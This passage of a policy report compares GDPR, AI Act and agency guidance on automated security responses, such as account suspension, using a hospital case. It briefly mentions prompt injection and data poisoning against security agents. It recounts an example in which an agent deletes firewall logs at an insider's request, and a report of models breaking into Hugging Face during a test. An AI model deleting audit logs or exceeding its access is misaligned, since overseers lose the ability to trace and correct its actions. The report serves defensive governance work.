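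Even if Article 22 of the GDPR applies, it allows solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis at work because an employee can't easily refuse. Recital 71 mentions the security and reliability of a service among the purposes for which a law may authorise such decisions. It is unclear whether a general legal duty to keep data secure counts as authorisation, or whether a law has to authorise this kind of decision expressly.

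If the hospital relies on a contract or consent, the doctor must at least be able to ask for a person to intervene, to give their own side and to contest the decision. In practice, the hospital needs a help desk that the doctor can reach at night and without the suspended account.

Article 22 is much less likely to apply to the service account, because the account belongs to a program. Patients may suffer if their records are unavailable, but the software assessed the program's behaviour rather than theirs.

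### What the agencies recommend

Four documents give the advice most relevant to automated response. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partners, covers systems that collect logs and raise alerts (SIEM) and systems that run playbooks (SOAR). Its examples of automated response include quarantining machines and revoking credentials. The agencies warn that a badly configured platform may mistake normal behaviour for an attack and disrupt services. They consider SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations without an established SIEM and an experienced security team, and suggest involving developers and lawyers as well as security staff when deciding what to automate.

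*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the American agency CISA and eight other agencies, covers computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps. It would be relevant to the hospital if the suspended account controlled the ventilation. The agencies want AI-enabled processes to be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control. They also make Axelsson's point that operators should compare false positives with the base rate of true positives.

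*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), a joint publication by six agencies from five countries, is stricter and recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Later the same month, ASD's ACSC (2026) published advice on using AI for cyber defence.

The table compares the four documents with the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

| Text | Actions that need approval | What to log | Manipulated inputs |
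|---|---|---|---|
| ASD's ACSC on playbook systems, May 2025 | No list; the organisation chooses what to automate | As a starting point, security and administrative events for a year and background logs for 90 days | Warns that a new baseline may treat an existing intruder as normal; doesn't mention forged alerts |
| CISA on physical equipment, December 2025 | Active control of equipment, with limits on AI acting without a human in the loop | The AI's inputs and outputs, under an identity separate from those of users and machines | Adversarial inputs and data poisoning |
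| ASD's ACSC on agents, May 2026 | High-impact actions, such as system resets or deleting critical records | Prompts, tool calls, reasoning, decisions, actions and changes in permissions | Prompt injection, poisoned data and misleading tool descriptions |
| ASD's ACSC on AI for defence, May 2026 | High-impact or state-changing actions | Enough to trace inputs, authority and the effect of outputs on decisions | Prompt injection, including through logs, and poisoning |
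| AI Act, high-risk systems only | None in general | Events, for at least six months | Poisoned data and inputs designed to cause mistakes |

Only the last row is law. The advice in the other rows may still have some legal weight, because the GDPR requires security measures to be appropriate and to take account of the state of the art. A regulator investigating a harmful suspension could ask why the hospital ignored well-known recommendations.

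### Where the advice is unclear

The Australian advice on AI for defence recommends human approval of state-changing actions, but its next recommendation allows autonomous actions that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. The most sensible reading is that a person can approve a type of action in advance instead of approving each use. Requiring approval for each use would rule out almost every automated response, since even suspending an account changes the state of a system. ASD's ACSC also describes AI running several playbooks in parallel at machine speed, with human oversight for high-impact decisions, which supports this reading.

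This is harder to reconcile with the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks, since an agent that can suspend a hospital's accounts is not low-risk. One solution is to let a playbook make the urgent change while the agent gathers evidence and proposes next steps.

The advice on agents also recommends that an agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. This is safe for an agent that processes invoices, but a security agent that stops may leave an intruder free to continue. The hospital would have to decide beforehand what the system should do while the agent waits, such as require a second proof of identity.

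The newer documents call for much more on logging than the older one. ASD's ACSC wants records of an agent's internal reasoning as well as its actions, but acknowledges that these logs can be so large and repetitive that useful information is hard to find. It also recommends denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out. In its example, a malicious insider asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

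The 90-day starting point for keeping background logs may be too short. For espionage, Kutscher gives a median of 122 days before detection. By then, the logs from the first month would be gone. The agencies do advise organisations to adjust this period based on how quickly they detect threats.

The advice on manipulated inputs has a larger gap. The 2026 documents cover planted text fairly well, although the filters they recommend for agents performed very badly in Shah's tests. But neither those documents nor the guidance on playbook systems discusses an attacker who sets off genuine alerts to get a legitimate user locked out. A hospital could follow all this advice and still have its doctors locked out by a stranger entering wrong passwords for their accounts. The closest any of the guidance comes is a suggested question for vendors that mentions abuse of feedback loops.

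The advice has changed little since May. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, ASD (2026) again recommended setting approval points for higher-risk activities and ensuring that people can review, audit and, where necessary, reverse AI actions.

American guidance on AI and cybersecurity is less settled. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of its three focus areas is using AI for defence, which includes automated incident response, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. The draft also emphasises human oversight of actions that involve AI, according to the National Law Review. The details may change, since NIST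 was still analysing more than 1,400 comments in April 2026, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026). The profile builds on a voluntary framework and would not create legal duties by itself.

### The hospital's two accounts

Under the Australian advice on AI for defence, the hospital could let its software suspend the doctor's account immediately. The suspension affects one person and is easy to reverse if someone is on duty, so the hospital would only need to approve this type of response in advance. The software should also record which signals led to the suspension, so staff can check them if the doctor objects.

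The service account is different because suspending it cuts off the whole hospital. Both 2026 documents recommend human approval for high-impact actions like this. The 2025 guidance on playbook systems has no such rule and leaves the decision to the hospital. The advice on agents would probably rule out giving a language-model agent authority over either account, since patient records are sensitive.

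The law gives less protection against the service account's suspension than the doctor's, even though the service account's does more harm. Article 22 might apply to the doctor's suspension but probably doesn't apply to the service account's, and Article 14 probably covers neither. More general duties still apply to the service account. Article 32 of the GDPR requires appropriate measures to keep systems that process personal data available and to restore access promptly after an incident. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires member states to make larger hospitals plan for incidents and keep their services running. Neither has a rule on whether a person must approve the suspension, so the hospital has to decide that for itself.
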